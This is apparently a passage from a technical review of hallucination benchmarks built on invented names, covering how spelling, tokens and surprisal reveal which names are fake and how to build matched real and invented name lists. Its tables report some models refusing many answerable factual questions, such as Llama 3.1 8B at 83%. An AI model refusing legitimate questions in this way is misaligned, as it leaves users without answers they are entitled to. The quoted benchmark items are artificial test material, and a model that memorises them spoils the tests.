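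All 13 models accepted fewer of these names than of the recombined ones, averaging 24% against 58%. One passage in the paper describes GeneratedEntities as the harder task, but the figures show the opposite. The table gives the rates for six of the models. Its last column comes from PreciseWikiQA, a separate HalluLens task, and shows how often each model declined to answer factual questions based on Wikipedia.

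| Model | Accepted recombined names | Accepted names invented by models | Refused questions about real facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11% | 2% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 7% | 83% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 60% | 13% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 19% | 4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67% | 15% | 20% |
| Mistral 7B | 95% | 78% | 8% |

Llama 3.1 8B looks excellent in the first two columns, but it also refused 83% of questions that had answers. Claude 3 Sonnet refused over half of the real questions but still accepted most of the recombined names.

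The method used to invent names changed the models' ranking less than it changed their acceptance rates. The 13 models form 78 pairs, and 62 of them ranked in the same order on both parts of the test. Either part is therefore somewhat reliable for judging which of two models accepts fewer invented names. This agreement does not show that the ranking measures knowledge, because a model that refuses readily will do well on both parts.

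An earlier benchmark, *HypoTermQA* (Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel, 2024), used only GPT-3.5 to generate its hypothetical terms. It prompted the model for 50 terms in each of 20 popular topics, with each term made of several common words. A web search found that 210 of the 1,000 terms were already in use. The remaining terms include "Turbo-jump dribble", a supposed basketball move.

These terms are made of familiar words, so their spelling doesn't reveal that they are invented. The remaining cue is whether the words belong together, but real names can also combine words that don't seem to. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel point out that "Platypus" is a real language model, while "Wolf" was not one when they wrote, and the names alone don't show which is real.

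Each test question in HypoTermQA joins an invented term to a real one, such as "alley-oop". An answer is valid only if it avoids accepting the invented term and uses the real one in its proper sense. GPT-3.5 gave valid answers to 5.7% of these questions and Llama 2 70B to 5.6%. A model can also fail by mishandling the real term or leaving out either term, so these figures are not abstention rates. On control questions with two real terms, they succeeded 70% and 62% of the time. Both models scored higher on a small set of questions written by Llama 2 instead of GPT-3.5, which again suggests that the generator affects the result.

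### Filling templates

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) took many of the invented names in *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge* from a website that generates names for fantasy fiction. They inserted these into question templates, along with real names from the same broad categories, so a model might be asked for the capital of "Eprurg" or the capital of France. When asked about the predators of "Ruksoup", an invented animal, Vicuna 13B replied that humans hunt it for its meat.

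UnknownBench has two further sets of questions, one of which contains false premises about real things and no invented names. Across all three sets, GPT-4 refused 65% of the unanswerable questions and 12% of the answerable ones. The base version of Llama 2 7B, which was not trained to follow instructions, refused 7% of each.

When real and invented names appear in the same template, the surrounding wording can't reveal which ones are invented. If a model responds differently to "Eprurg" and "France", the difference must come from the name. But the two names are spelled very differently, so the model could be responding to the spelling or to what it knows about the country.

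Liu and colleagues used perplexity, which rises with the average surprisal per token, to measure how unpredictable each question was to the Llama 2 models. They treated high perplexity as a sign that a model was uncertain, but a strange string of letters also raises it.

*Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SyntHal, a benchmark with 200 prompts for each of 15 relations, such as a company's chief executive or a landmark's country. Its invented names combine parts from fixed pools, as in "Dalete Systems" for a company and "Tedoso Hall" for a landmark. The model can infer the kind of entity from ordinary words like "Systems" and "Hall". A check against Wikipedia and Wikidata cleared 2,995 of the 3,000 prompts.

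To find out why some relations produce more fabrication than others, one study measured how well a single linear formula could convert a model's internal representation of a subject into its representation of the right answer for each relation. The formula worked well for a landmark's country and less well for a company's chief executive. Models fabricated more often on relations where the formula worked better, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84 in the four main models. This may be because a model can easily produce a plausible country for any landmark, even one it has no information about.

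The names also differ between relations, which complicates this result. Invented stars have labels like "Bolo-03459", which resemble catalogue numbers, while invented companies have pronounceable names. Lu and colleagues therefore adjusted for the length of the name and prompt, and separately for a language model's ratings of how much each name seemed to refer to something real. The correlation across all four models remained between 0.67 and 0.70. This analysis handles the form of names more carefully than the other benchmarks do, but it cannot show whether invented names resemble real ones because it compares them only with one another.

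### Altering a real item

A tester can alter a name, a question or a set of facts. Dasu and colleagues used misspelled names of software packages. For the third set in UnknownBench, Liu and colleagues altered real search queries by replacing one noun in each with an invented word. "What is the orange stuff on my sushi?" became a question about the orange stuff on "my Wazzasoft". This keeps nearly the whole sentence, but the invented word stands out among the ordinary ones. A reader can also sometimes guess the original noun from context. In a question about when "the new 20 dollar Nettereuer" would come out, the missing word is probably "bill". Google's PaLM answered that the new $20 Nettereuer was due in early 2023.

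*ALCUNA* (Yin, Huang and Wan, 2023) invents organisms by altering facts about real ones. Its program picks a real species from an online encyclopedia of organisms and creates a relative that inherits some of its properties, loses others, and borrows more from related species. The program also shifts numbers such as body mass by a small random amount. To name the new organism, it splits the names of related species into word pieces, then takes the first piece from one name, the second from another, and so on. "Alcuna", for example, comes from "alpaca" and "vicuna". Biologists often reuse parts of existing names in the same way, so the invented name suits its category.

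The benchmark has 84,351 questions about 3,554 such organisms, but it does not test abstention. Each prompt supplies the facts about the organism, and the model has to use them without confusing the organism with its real parent. ChatGPT answered up to 82% of the simplest questions correctly, but no more than 42% of those that required it to connect the new facts with what it had learned in training.

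Yin and colleagues also tested the effect of names directly, which few others have done. They named the same organisms in two ways, with a random string of letters and with the parent's name changed by one letter. The three models in this comparison confused the organism with its parent slightly more often when the names were similar, even though the prompt contained all the facts the models needed.

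### Real names for comparison

A benchmark also needs real names of the same form to show that a model can tell invented things from real ones. The table compares the six benchmarks on this point.

| Source | Real items for comparison | Matched to the invented names on form? |
|---|---|---|
| Jung and Gonen | Common and rare concepts from the same sources, chosen by frequency | No |
| Bang and colleagues | None in this task; a separate task asks about real facts | No |
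| Liu and colleagues | Real names in the same question templates, and the original search queries | No |
| Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel | Wikipedia titles close to the invented term in meaning or wording | No |
| Lu and colleagues | A separate set of real subjects for the same relations | No |
| Yin and colleagues | Real parent species, as the basis for the invented ones | No |

HypoTermQA comes closest to choosing its real items individually, but items similar in meaning or wording can still differ in form. A search for titles resembling "Turbo-jump dribble" returned the song title "Jump, Jive an' Wail", which shares one word with it but differs in length, rhythm and punctuation. PhantomBench's rare concepts come from the same fields as its invented ones, so they share much of their vocabulary. But only the invented ones were made by cutting and joining, so a detector could learn to spot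 the joins.

One way to test for such cues is to train a form-only classifier, which tries to separate real names from invented ones by their wording alone. None of the six papers reports one, so we cannot tell how much of the gap between GPT-4's refusal rates of 65% and 12% came from knowing which entities exist and how much came from the wording of names like "Eprurg".

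## Which features of a name reveal that it is invented

"Eprurg" and "France" differ in their letters, their number of tokens and how often they appear in writing. Names of several words can differ in further ways, because the words also have to fit together and suit the field. Most of these differences come from an identifiable step in making the names, and testers can measure them before they question a model.

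### Characters and length

The smallest cues, such as odd capitalization, are easy to miss because the program that generates the names adds them by accident. Jung and Gonen's program stores each common word sequence with its usual capitalization and then attaches other words to it. "Tropical depression" usually comes first in a name, so it probably kept its capital when the program added "Ava" to make "Ava Tropical depression". Another invented event, "triathlon at the Shooting Championships", begins with a lowercase letter.

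Numbers can be an even clearer sign that a name is invented. The program replaces each number in a real name with a marker for its length and later fills the gap with random digits. A four-digit number has to begin with 1 or 2, and if it begins with 2, the next digit has to be 0, 1 or 2, so any year from 1000 to 2299 is possible. Nearly all real championships and elections with a year in their name took place between 1800 and 2029, but if the program draws the digits evenly, only about 15% of the results fall in that range. A classifier could learn to identify invented names by years outside it, such as 1342 for an election.

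The program can also change a name's length. Turning "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry" keeps the number of words but adds six letters, and a blend of two long words will often be longer than the word it replaces.

A tester can look for such cues by counting the letters, words, capitals, digits and hyphens in each name and comparing the real and invented lists. The whole distribution matters, because lists with the same average can still differ. If real names have between 5 and 35 letters and invented ones between 18 and 22, both lists may average 20, but anyone could safely label a 33-letter name as real. To compare letter sequences within words, testers can use positional counts and edit distances, as psycholinguists do.

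### Tokens

A model's tokenizer keeps frequent strings whole, so invented names tend to take more and rarer tokens than famous names of the same length.

Tokenizers often split words without regard to the parts a reader would notice. Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pseudowords as probes* that GPT-4o treats "glass" as one token but splits "glitter" into "gl" and "itter", and "glisten" into "g" and "listen". They found the same unevenness in invented Italian words. GPT-4o splits "mesetta" into "mes" and "etta", which is an Italian ending, but breaks "silargloipe" into "sil", "arg", "lo" and "ipe". Both words were generated by Wuggy and follow Italian spelling patterns.

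These splits affect how models compare words. Chen and colleagues cite work by Haslett in which models wrongly judged the French verb form "entrons" to be unlike "portons" and "sortons", although all three end in "-ons". The tokenizer had put the ending of "entrons" inside a longer token, "rons".

Testers can measure this cue exactly by running every name through the tokenizer of the model under test and comparing the real and invented names on number of tokens, tokens per letter and frequency of the rarest token. They have to repeat this for each model family, since two lists that match under one tokenizer may differ under another. Rare tokens can also have embeddings of unusual magnitude, which a detector could use as a second sign of rarity.

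### Words that do not belong together

Recombination often leaves an awkward join. In "Delta Air train crash", "train" has a high surprisal because a model assigns most of the probability after "Delta Air" to "Lines", while "crash" is easy to predict after "train". Suppose the three transitions have surprisals of 2, 13 and 3 bits. The average is an unremarkable 6 bits, but the maximum, called the word-boundary surprisal, is 13 bits and occurs at the join.

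Jung and Gonen tested whether such features predict fabrication. Seven open-weight models answered four types of question about each invented concept, which gave 28 responses per concept. A concept's hallucination rate is the share of its responses that were fabrications. They ranked the concepts by this rate and by each feature, then correlated the rate ranking with each feature ranking.

| Feature of the invented concept | Correlation with hallucination rate | Models that agreed |
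|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the real concept it came from | 0.21 | 7 of 7 |
| Highest surprisal at a word boundary | −0.20 | 7 of 7 |
| Log-probability of the whole name | 0.19 | 7 of 7 |
| Similarity between its words (fastText) | 0.11 | 6 of 7 |
| Similarity between its words (e5) | −0.03 | 4 of 7 |

In each of the top three rows, the more plausible an invented name was, the more the models fabricated about it. The effect is small. With a correlation of 0.2, the models would fabricate more about the more plausible of two names in roughly 57 of every 100 pairs, compared with 50 by chance.

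Form may matter more than this. Each rate is based on only 28 responses, and that noise weakens the correlations. The names also vary less than names in general do, because one program designed to produce plausible names generated them all. The agreement among the seven models is weaker evidence than seven separate experiments would be, because all the models answered questions about the same names. The three features also overlap, since a name that stays close to its source keeps more of the original word transitions, which raises its probability.

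The two measures of word similarity give different results, perhaps because they capture different things. FastText represents a word by the letter sequences inside it, so it may rate "carcinoma" and "lymphoma" as similar partly because of their shared ending. E5 represents the meaning of whole passages. If the fit between meanings drove fabrication, the effect should have appeared at least as clearly with E5 as with FastText.

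These correlations compare invented names only with one another. They show which features go with fabricated answers, but a feature can distinguish invented names from real ones without affecting how a model answers. For example, a misplaced capital may make no difference to Mistral's answers and still be enough for a probe to identify the name as invented.

### Specificity

Jung and Gonen asked two fluent English speakers to rate names from 1 to 5 for specificity and for plausibility, meaning how well-formed they seemed. The instructions included the examples "War in Europe", which could describe dozens of events, and "1920 War of Southern Sea", which sounds like the name of one. The raters judged 50 invented terms alongside 10 rare real ones, and 60 invented entities alongside 12 rare real ones.

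| | Invented | Real | p-value | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entities, specificity | 2.64 | 3.62 | 0.02 | 0.55 |
| Entities, plausibility | 3.71 | 4.29 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Terms, specificity | 3.06 | 3.25 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Terms, plausibility | 3.89 | 3.50 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

Agreement is on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect.

The invented entities were a full point vaguer than real ones, probably because the program builds them on recurring word sequences. "Methods in Intelligent Human", for example, contains no rare words. Vague names also make answers harder to score. A model can explain "purple vegetable" without inventing anything, because the phrase already means something.

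Jung and Gonen describe the plausibility of invented and real entities as comparable because the difference was not statistically significant. With only 12 real names, that conclusion is too strong. The Mann–Whitney test they used measures the same quantity as the AUROC, and for 60 invented and 12 real names, the result is significant at the 5% level only when the AUROC reaches about 0.68. Their p-value of 0.08 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.66, so the raters' plausibility scores alone would have ranked the real name above the invented one in about two of every three pairs. For specificity, where the difference was significant, the AUROC is about 0.71.

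The ratings for terms are even weaker evidence about matching. The two raters found the invented terms slightly more plausible than the real ones, but they hardly agreed on which terms looked well-formed. Neither rater was required to know any medicine or law, and a doctor might see at once whether "levamisole dermatitis" is an odd name for a rash.

Testers who cannot afford many raters can roughly estimate how specific a name is from the frequency of its rarest word. They can also count how many names contain a place, a person or a date.

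### Similarity to a real name

An invented name that closely resembles a real one can reveal how it was made, as "addomen" does by differing from "abdomen" in one letter. The usual measure of resemblance is the edit distance divided by the length of the longer string. For example, "constantflow element" is one space short of the 21-character "constant flow element", a distance of about 0.05. Real names also resemble each other, as "hepatitis B" and "hepatitis C" do, so testers need to take the same measurement for real and invented names.

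The evidence on how this cue affects models seems contradictory. Jung and Gonen found that fabrication rose with similarity to the source. But the models that Dasu and colleagues tested fabricated on only 14% of prompts with misspelled package names, which were the invented names closest to real ones.

Scoring is part of the explanation. Dasu and colleagues counted a response as correct if it fixed the misspelling and used the real package. Jung and Gonen counted a response as an abstention if it told the user that the name might be a mistake for another. If the model described a similar real concept without mentioning the switch, the response usually counted as a hallucination. For example, a model asked about the invented "deathinducing excitation" might describe the real "death-inducing signaling complex".

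Jung and Gonen looked for one kind of silent switch, in which the model makes a small edit that turns the invented name into one found in their corpus. They found 327 such responses and inspected 97, which covered 50 invented concepts. The model had merely respelled the name for 25 of these concepts, so the "invented" concept arguably existed. It had switched to a different concept for 20, and the other five were unclear. Reclassifying all 327 responses as abstentions would lower the benchmark's average hallucination rate by only 0.45 percentage points. Such cases would matter much more in a test built entirely from small misspellings.

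### The naming conventions of a field

A name can use ordinary words in a sensible order and still break the naming conventions of its field. Species names have two parts in Latin form, software packages have short names without spaces, and the names of laws often include a year. People who invent names without knowing these conventions will break them, and a program that follows them too strictly will produce names more regular than the real ones.

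In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026) invented 200 bacterial names in four groups of 50, graded by how closely they follow naming conventions. The least realistic group pairs English words, as in "Amber Field". Another pairs Latin words, as in "Solispira lumina". In the other two groups, half of each name is real. "Mycobacterium ferrum" has a real genus, which is the first part of a species name, and "Temporibacter coli" has a real second part.

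The study's project page, *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, explains that the realistic names are hard to reject because biologists coin species names in a rigid format, so a genuine new species also looks familiar at first sight. Some of the page's own examples are easier to reject. "Escherichia phantasmus" contains "phantasm", and the "Pseudobacterium" in "Pseudobacterium imaginarius" means "false bacterium". The ending of "imaginarius" is also wrong in Latin, because "bacterium" is neuter and the adjective should be "imaginarium". A taxonomist would notice this error, and a classifier trained on thousands of real species names could learn to detect it.

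Münch and colleagues asked 57 models released between 2023 and 2025 to rate their knowledge of each invented species as limited, moderate or extensive, or to answer "NA" if it was not a recognised species. Any rating other than "NA" counted as a hallucination. Overall, 34% of responses were hallucinations, with rates ranging from 0.5% for GPT-5 nano to 92% for Llama 3.2 3B.

These totals combine the four groups, but they limit how much a name's realism can have mattered for the models with the highest and lowest totals. Llama 3.2 3B rejected only 16 of the 200 names. Even if all 16 were English word pairs, it claimed some knowledge of at least 34 of the 50 bacteria with names like "Amber Field". GPT-5 nano rejected 199 names, so it rejected at least 49 in every group. The form of the name could have a large effect only in models with totals between these two.

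GPT-5 nano's near-perfect score also has a drawback. When Münch and colleagues asked 22 models to rate their knowledge of 3,884 real species, GPT-5 nano and GPT-4 answered "NA" about twice as often as the others. All 22 models agreed on a rating for only 91 of the species. Münch and colleagues attribute many of the strongest disagreements to the form of the names, such as spelling variants ("terra" and "terrae"), recent reclassifications and the prefix "pseudo-", which appears in both halves of *Rhodopseudomonas pseudopalustris*. Models seem able to react to the wording of real names as well as invented ones.

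Naming conventions also differ between branches of software. Dasu and colleagues found a 94% fabrication rate for nonexistent npm packages, the highest of any type of request in their benchmark. The rate was 87% for invented Rust packages, 76% for C header files, 63% for both Go and Python modules, and 33% for Java. One possible reason is that npm names are loosely regulated. Developers join a few technical words with hyphens, so "express-fastrouter" looks like a real package. Java names more often follow a fixed hierarchy that begins with the publisher, so an invented name can be wrong in more ways. But models may also know the Java libraries better.

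The benchmark has only 12 prompts about nonexistent npm packages and 10 about Rust packages, so the exact percentages depend on a few names. The npm result is still consistent across the list, with ten of the 12 prompts fooling at least 16 of the 17 models. Even MiniMax-M3, which had the lowest hallucination rate overall, described the nonexistent "@secure-io/sanitize" as a lightweight library from Microsoft. The "@" and slash follow npm's format for packages published by an organisation, which may have prompted the model to name one.

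Testers can turn a field's written naming rules into checks, for example on Latin endings or permitted characters, and report how many real and invented names pass. Unwritten habits are harder to list, so testers can instead compare how often each word ending, prefix and separator occurs in the real and the invented names.

### Names that their inventors favour

A language model asked for many invented names will repeat some of them. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) reports on 20,000 short stories collected from four models by different developers. "Elias" appeared in 26.5% of the stories, "Mara" in 16.7% and "Elara" in 13.1%. "Elias" occurred 2,428 times per million words, about 900 times as often as in a collection of recent novels.

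An ordinary first name like "Elias" becomes a cue only when it is much more common among a benchmark's invented people than among its real ones. If a quarter of the invented people are called Elias and hardly any of the real ones are, a classifier can identify that quarter by learning one word, even though the name wouldn't show that any single person was invented.

Hamilton and Mimno could not explain the habit by how common the names are in training data. The 11 words most typical of the generated stories include these three names. In OLMo 3, whose training data is public, only about 4% of the stories used in the later stages of training contained any of those 11 words. Those stages teach a model to follow instructions and produce responses people prefer, and they seem able to turn a minor pattern into a dominant one.

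Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, measure repetition as the chance that two characters picked at random have the same name. If a list has N names in total and name i occurs cᵢ times, this chance is

Σ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) / N(N − 1)

One measure of repetition is the chance that two randomly chosen characters share a name. For ten characters, with three Elaras, two Eliases and five other names used once each, it is (3 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (10 × 9), or about 9%. The average across the models compared was 7.3%, and a typical model used its most common name for more than a fifth of its characters. The measure needs no list of suspicious names, so testers can apply it to any field and to parts of names, such as the first word of each invented company.

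Banning a model's favourite names replaces one cue with another. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues banned each model's 20 most frequent names, the favourite's share fell to 8%, but new favourites such as "Hemlock" and "Fitzwilliam" replaced the old ones. The names also became stranger, and the share of characters in English stories whose first name appears in official US records fell from 52% to 20%. In a similar comparison for German, the share fell from 43% to 9%. Llama 3.3 70B, which had seldom named its characters before, used "Zorvath" 78 times under the ban. Asking models in general terms to avoid clichéd names made no significant difference.

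These figures come from fiction, where a fantasy name is often appropriate, and models may repeat themselves less when they invent companies or diseases. But HypoTermQA asked models to brainstorm names, as did Bang and colleagues, and this invites the same kind of repetition. Having several models propose names, as Bang and colleagues did, helps only if the models favour different names. But Hamilton and Mimno found that nearly all the typical words appeared in stories by all four models.

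People also reuse favourite words when they invent names. Dasu and colleagues wrote their prompts by hand, and the nonexistent components quoted in their paper include "torchtext.secure_tokenizers", "@secure-io/sanitize", "-Zsecure-runtime", "express-fastrouter" and "rsa_fastfactor.h". A classifier given a few of these examples might do well by labelling any name that contains "secure" or "fast" as invented.

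### Whether models respond to form as people do

Psycholinguists chose their matching criteria because those properties affect human readers. If models respond to other properties, a list well matched for people may still contain cues for a model.

Chen and colleagues compared the meanings that people and models associate with invented words. In one experiment, 60 Italian speakers saw a real word and two pseudowords, such as "alcolismo" (alcoholism) with "enfi" and "mavinchi", and chose the pseudoword closer in meaning to the real word. In another, 60 different people chose which of two real words was closer in meaning to a pseudoword. Each experiment had 50 items. The researchers gave the same choices to five language models and to fastText, which works from overlapping letter sequences.

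When both options were pseudowords, fastText matched individual participants' choices 66.3% of the time. The language models did so 48.5% to 58.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Only Minerva 7B, a model trained largely on Italian, did significantly better than chance, and only with one of two prompts. Its advantage was no longer significant on the items that all five models had answered properly. When the options were real words, four of the models beat chance with at least one prompt, with scores up to 59.7%, and fastText scored 58.1%.

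The people often disagreed, which limits how well any model could match them. The average disagreement per item was equivalent to a split of about 71 to 29, so a model that always sided with the majority would match an individual only around 70% of the time. By that standard fastText did very well, but it had an advantage because the experimenters had used it to select the related and unrelated options. The language models were also inconsistent between runs. GPT-4o, for instance, gave the same answer in all three runs on 32% to 60% of items, depending on the experiment and prompt.

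Chen and colleagues suggest two explanations, tokenization and a shortage of Italian training text. If a tokenizer splits "silargloipe" into four arbitrary pieces, the model may have little access to the letter patterns that guide a reader. However, the study concerns what pseudowords suggest, and people who agree about that could still disagree about which ones look real. The models also date from 2024 and 2025.

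Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2025), in *Subword models struggle with word learning, but surprisal hides it*, tested the distinction between words and nonwords more directly. They used Wuggy to derive nonwords from 1,000 common and 1,000 rare English words, such as "monding" from "sending". A model passed an item if the real word had the lower surprisal after nothing but a space. (The paper illustrates the task with "moggie" as a nonword, although in Britain a moggie is a cat.)

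Models that process text letter by letter chose the common word over its nonword in 97% to 99% of pairs, even the smallest, which had half a million parameters. The best model that uses ordinary tokens reached 87.8%, although it was far larger and was trained on far more text. One version of GPT-2 scored 35.6%, so it usually chose the nonword.

Some of this gap may arise because the researchers averaged surprisal over the tokens in each string. Suppose "sending" is one token with a surprisal of 14 bits, while "monding" is two tokens, with 16 bits for "mond" and 4 for a predictable "ing". The nonword is less likely overall, at 20 bits against 14, but its average is only 10. Testers should therefore report both the total and the average for invented names, because splitting a name into more tokens can lower its average and make it look more ordinary.

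Context also changes the result. When the strings appeared in a sentence that suited the real word, nearly all the token-based models passed more than 90% of the items with common words. In sentences that did not suit it, they passed only about 70% to 85%. The surprisal of a name measured in isolation may therefore be a poor guide to how a model treats it within a question, so testers should measure it inside the prompts they intend to use.

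Human criteria are still worth applying because a classifier that reads letters can exploit any mismatch in spelling or length. But no number of human ratings can establish that two lists look alike to a model. Testing that requires measurements with the tokenizer and probabilities of each model under test.

Those probabilities need careful interpretation when comparing real and invented names, because they partly depend on how often models have read a word. "Sending" is less surprising than "monding" partly for this reason, and the same is true of the name of a real festival or disease. If a tester chooses real and invented names with equal surprisal in the model under test, this may favour real names that the model barely knows, and so remove some of the knowledge the test is supposed to detect.

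## Building matched sets of real and invented names

In the benchmarks described so far, the real and invented names were chosen separately, so the two lists can differ in any feature the designers overlooked. Psycholinguists avoid this problem by generating many more invented words than they need and keeping only those that closely match a real word. The same method works for names, with two complications. The real names may have appeared in a model's training data, which distorts some obvious measures of their form, and an invented name may turn out to belong to something real.

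### Choosing the real names

Each list should cover one narrow category, such as English towns or species of bacteria, because a name that suits one category can look wrong in another. Most of the real names should be ones the model has had a chance to learn about. A model should abstain when it has no information about a real town, so that town cannot show whether the model distinguishes real places from invented ones.

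The number of times a name appears in a large body of text is a reasonable guide to how well a model knows the thing it names. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) compared these counts with the factual accuracy of Pythia-12B, a model whose training text is public. Accuracy rose with how often the thing was mentioned under any name, and with how often the name used in the question appeared. Total mentions of the thing were the better predictor when the question used its standard name. Testers should therefore count a thing's alternative names as well, and use the most common one in the question.

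*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) introduces a more direct measure called NameRank. Thirty-six models answer the same open question about each person or thing, and the score is the share that give at least one true, specific fact they could not have guessed from the question. A score of 0.12 means that about four of the 36 recognised the name, and 0.90 means that nearly all did. Each name takes 36 answers and a judge to mark them, so NameRank suits a shortlist better than a first search.

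Testers can also match the difficulty of an existing test. Van Rijn and colleagues looked up how common LexTALE's real words were on Wikipedia and sampled nouns of about the same frequency. They dropped words that occurred often but in only a few articles, such as "hippocampus", because these tend to be jargon.

The most famous names are often impossible to match with invented ones. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) compared well-known and invented Polish names of roughly equal length, using a family of Polish models with two different tokenizers. For athletes, token count alone separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.681 under one tokenizer and 0.612 under the other. For writers and musicians, the AUROC was close to 0.5 under both. For cities, it was 0.637 under the first tokenizer, because a few major cities are single tokens there, while any invented place name takes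 several. Testers have to drop the names they can't match, so their results apply only to the less famous names that remain.

Once they have a list, testers can divide it at random into three groups:

- **Test names** appear in the questions.
- **Source names** supply the parts for invented names and never appear in the questions.
- **Scoring names** train the measure of form.

The source names have to stay out of the list because an invented name resembles the name it came from. If a probe trains on a real festival's name and is later tested on an altered copy of it, the similar wording will push the probe towards the label "real". Its score will then partly reflect how the tester split the list between training and testing.

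### From candidates to pairs

Next, the tester generates candidate names from the source names, using a program such as Wuggy for single words and recombination for longer names. *Prosodic Structure as a Critical Component in Phonemic Language Modelling* (Ku and Pierrehumbert, 2026) tested small language models on pairs of real and invented English words, and generated five times as many invented words as it needed for its ordinary pairs. Names have more features to match than single words do, so they probably need a larger surplus.

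The tester should check whether candidates exist before pairing them, because removing some changes the overall features of the group. The tester then measures every test name and every remaining candidate on length, number of tokens and the other features that can reveal whether a name is real or invented.

For sound patterns, Ku and Pierrehumbert used a score that adds up the log-probability of each sound given the two before it:

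S(w) = Σ log P(xᵢ | xᵢ₋₂, xᵢ₋₁)

The same formula works with letters. Scores are negative, and more typical words score closer to zero. The invented word "noment" scores −13.3 and the real word "gestalt" −39.9. Ku and Pierrehumbert based the score on type frequency, counting each word once.

They also reserved some probability for sequences that had never occurred. Suppose "th" is followed by another letter 90 times in a word list, and ten different letters appear in that position. The method divides each letter's count by 100 (90 + 10) instead of 90. A letter that follows "th" 45 times gets a probability of 45%, and 10% is left for letters that never follow "th" in the list. Without this reserve, one unseen sequence would give the whole name a probability of zero.

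Each invented word had to have exactly as many sounds as its real partner, and their scores could differ by at most 2.0. If the scores use natural logarithms, this limit is fairly loose, since it allows one word to be about 7.4 times as probable as the other. In practice the limit hardly mattered, because Ku and Pierrehumbert chose the closest available candidate. The average difference was 0.19 in one group of ordinary pairs and 0.16 in the other, or a factor of about 1.2.

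The table shows the procedure applied to three places in Yorkshire, with made-up numbers. Both names in a pair must have the same number of letters and tokens, and their letter scores must be within 2.0 of each other.

| Name | Origin | Letters | Tokens | Letter score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wetherby | real | 8 | 3 | −17.0 |
| Skipton | real | 7 | 2 | −15.2 |
| York | real | 4 | 1 | −10.1 |
| Selderby | Selby + Enderby | 8 | 3 | −17.4 |
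| Kelswich | Kelso + Norwich | 8 | 3 | −20.3 |
| Thornby | Thornton + Whitby | 7 | 2 | −15.1 |
| Kelpton | Kelso + Repton | 7 | 2 | −14.9 |

Kelswich and Selderby both have the right length for Wetherby. Kelswich is 3.3 away, which is outside the tolerance, so the tester pairs Wetherby with Selderby, which is 0.4 away. Thornby is the closest candidate for Skipton, but it fails the existence check because it is a real village in Northamptonshire. Assuming nobody has used the name Kelpton, which is 0.3 away, the tester pairs it with Skipton. York has no partner because none of the candidates is a single token. The tester discards York, Kelswich and Thornby and keeps the two pairs.

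When names are matched on several continuous features, the tester needs to combine the differences into a single distance. One option is to divide the difference on each feature by that feature's standard deviation among the real names, then add up the results, so that a large gap in letter score counts about as much as a large gap in word frequency. Giving each real name its closest remaining candidate in turn can leave later names without a suitable match. Standard assignment algorithms avoid this by finding the set of pairs with the smallest total distance. The R package described in *LexOPS* (Taylor, Beith and Sereno, 2020) can be used to build controlled word lists.

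Even closely matched pairs leave a cue if the small differences all point the same way. If every invented name scores 0.1 below its real partner on some feature, anyone who sees both can always find the real one by choosing the higher score. *The Zero Resource Speech Benchmark 2021* (Nguyen, de Seyssel and colleagues, 2020) addresses this by balancing the direction of the differences. Its program considers several invented candidates for each real word and tries to make the real word score higher in half of the pairs, on every feature at once. After adding a pair, it checks whether the list has moved further from an even split, and if so tries another candidate.

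In their first version, the real word had the higher feature score in close to half of the pairs overall, but more often when it was common or short. So they repeated the balancing within groups of words of similar frequency and length. In the Yorkshire example, Wetherby scores higher than its partner and Skipton scores lower than its own, so the two pairs balance.

This method controls only the features that the tester specifies. Ku and Pierrehumbert examined 17,706 pairs of real and invented words from BabySLM, a later benchmark built with Wuggy and the methods of Nguyen and colleagues. The real word was more typical than the invented one in 58.1% of pairs when judged by two-sound sequences, and in 70.3% when judged by three-sound sequences. A model that had learned only which three-sound sequences are common would therefore score about 70% without having learned which words exist.

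### Over-matching

Matching names on typicality scores from the model under test risks over-matching, which means removing the differences in knowledge that the test is supposed to detect. The model's probabilities reflect every pattern it has learned, but they also depend on which names appeared in its training data.

In *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit to Human Reading Times?*, Oh and Schuler (2022) compared surprisal from models of different sizes in three families with how long people spent reading each word. The larger models predicted proper names so well that their surprisal underestimated people's reading times. For example, a model that has read "Elvis" can easily predict "Presley". For adjectives and for nouns other than names, average surprisal typically fell by more than 2 bits between the smallest and largest models.

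*A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) cites later work that found the same mismatch in models trained on text that excluded the test passages, which is evidence against the explanation that larger models had simply memorised them. Together, these studies show that a large model's probabilities for real names reflect a good deal besides form. But they all concern reading times, so they do not show how much over-matching would distort a test of invented names.

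As a made-up example, suppose a real name's form gives it a log-probability of −30 and the model's familiarity with the name adds 8, for a total of −22. An invented name gains nothing from familiarity, so one that also scores −22 must be 8 units more typical in form. The pair looks matched, but there is now a strong surface cue that makes the invented name look more real than the real one. A detector that relies on the model's familiarity with real names, a legitimate signal, will find no difference between the two.

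If the tester cannot find enough invented names that look so ordinary, only the real names with almost no familiarity bonus will find partners.

A character model, which predicts text letter by letter, can be very small, but that may not make it a safer choice. After training on ten million words of ordinary text, the character-based Llama models that Bunzeck and Zarrieß tested scored even rare real words above their Wuggy partners in 83% to 93% of pairs. Differences in form that Wuggy leaves behind may explain some of this result, but much of it probably comes from the models having learned the words.

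The solution is to train the character model only on the scoring names, so that it can learn how English towns are usually spelled without being trained on Wetherby or Skipton. The source names also have to stay out of its training data. A model trained on Selby and Enderby would have both halves of Selderby in its training data, so it would rate that name as more typical than an equally ordinary real name it had not been trained on.

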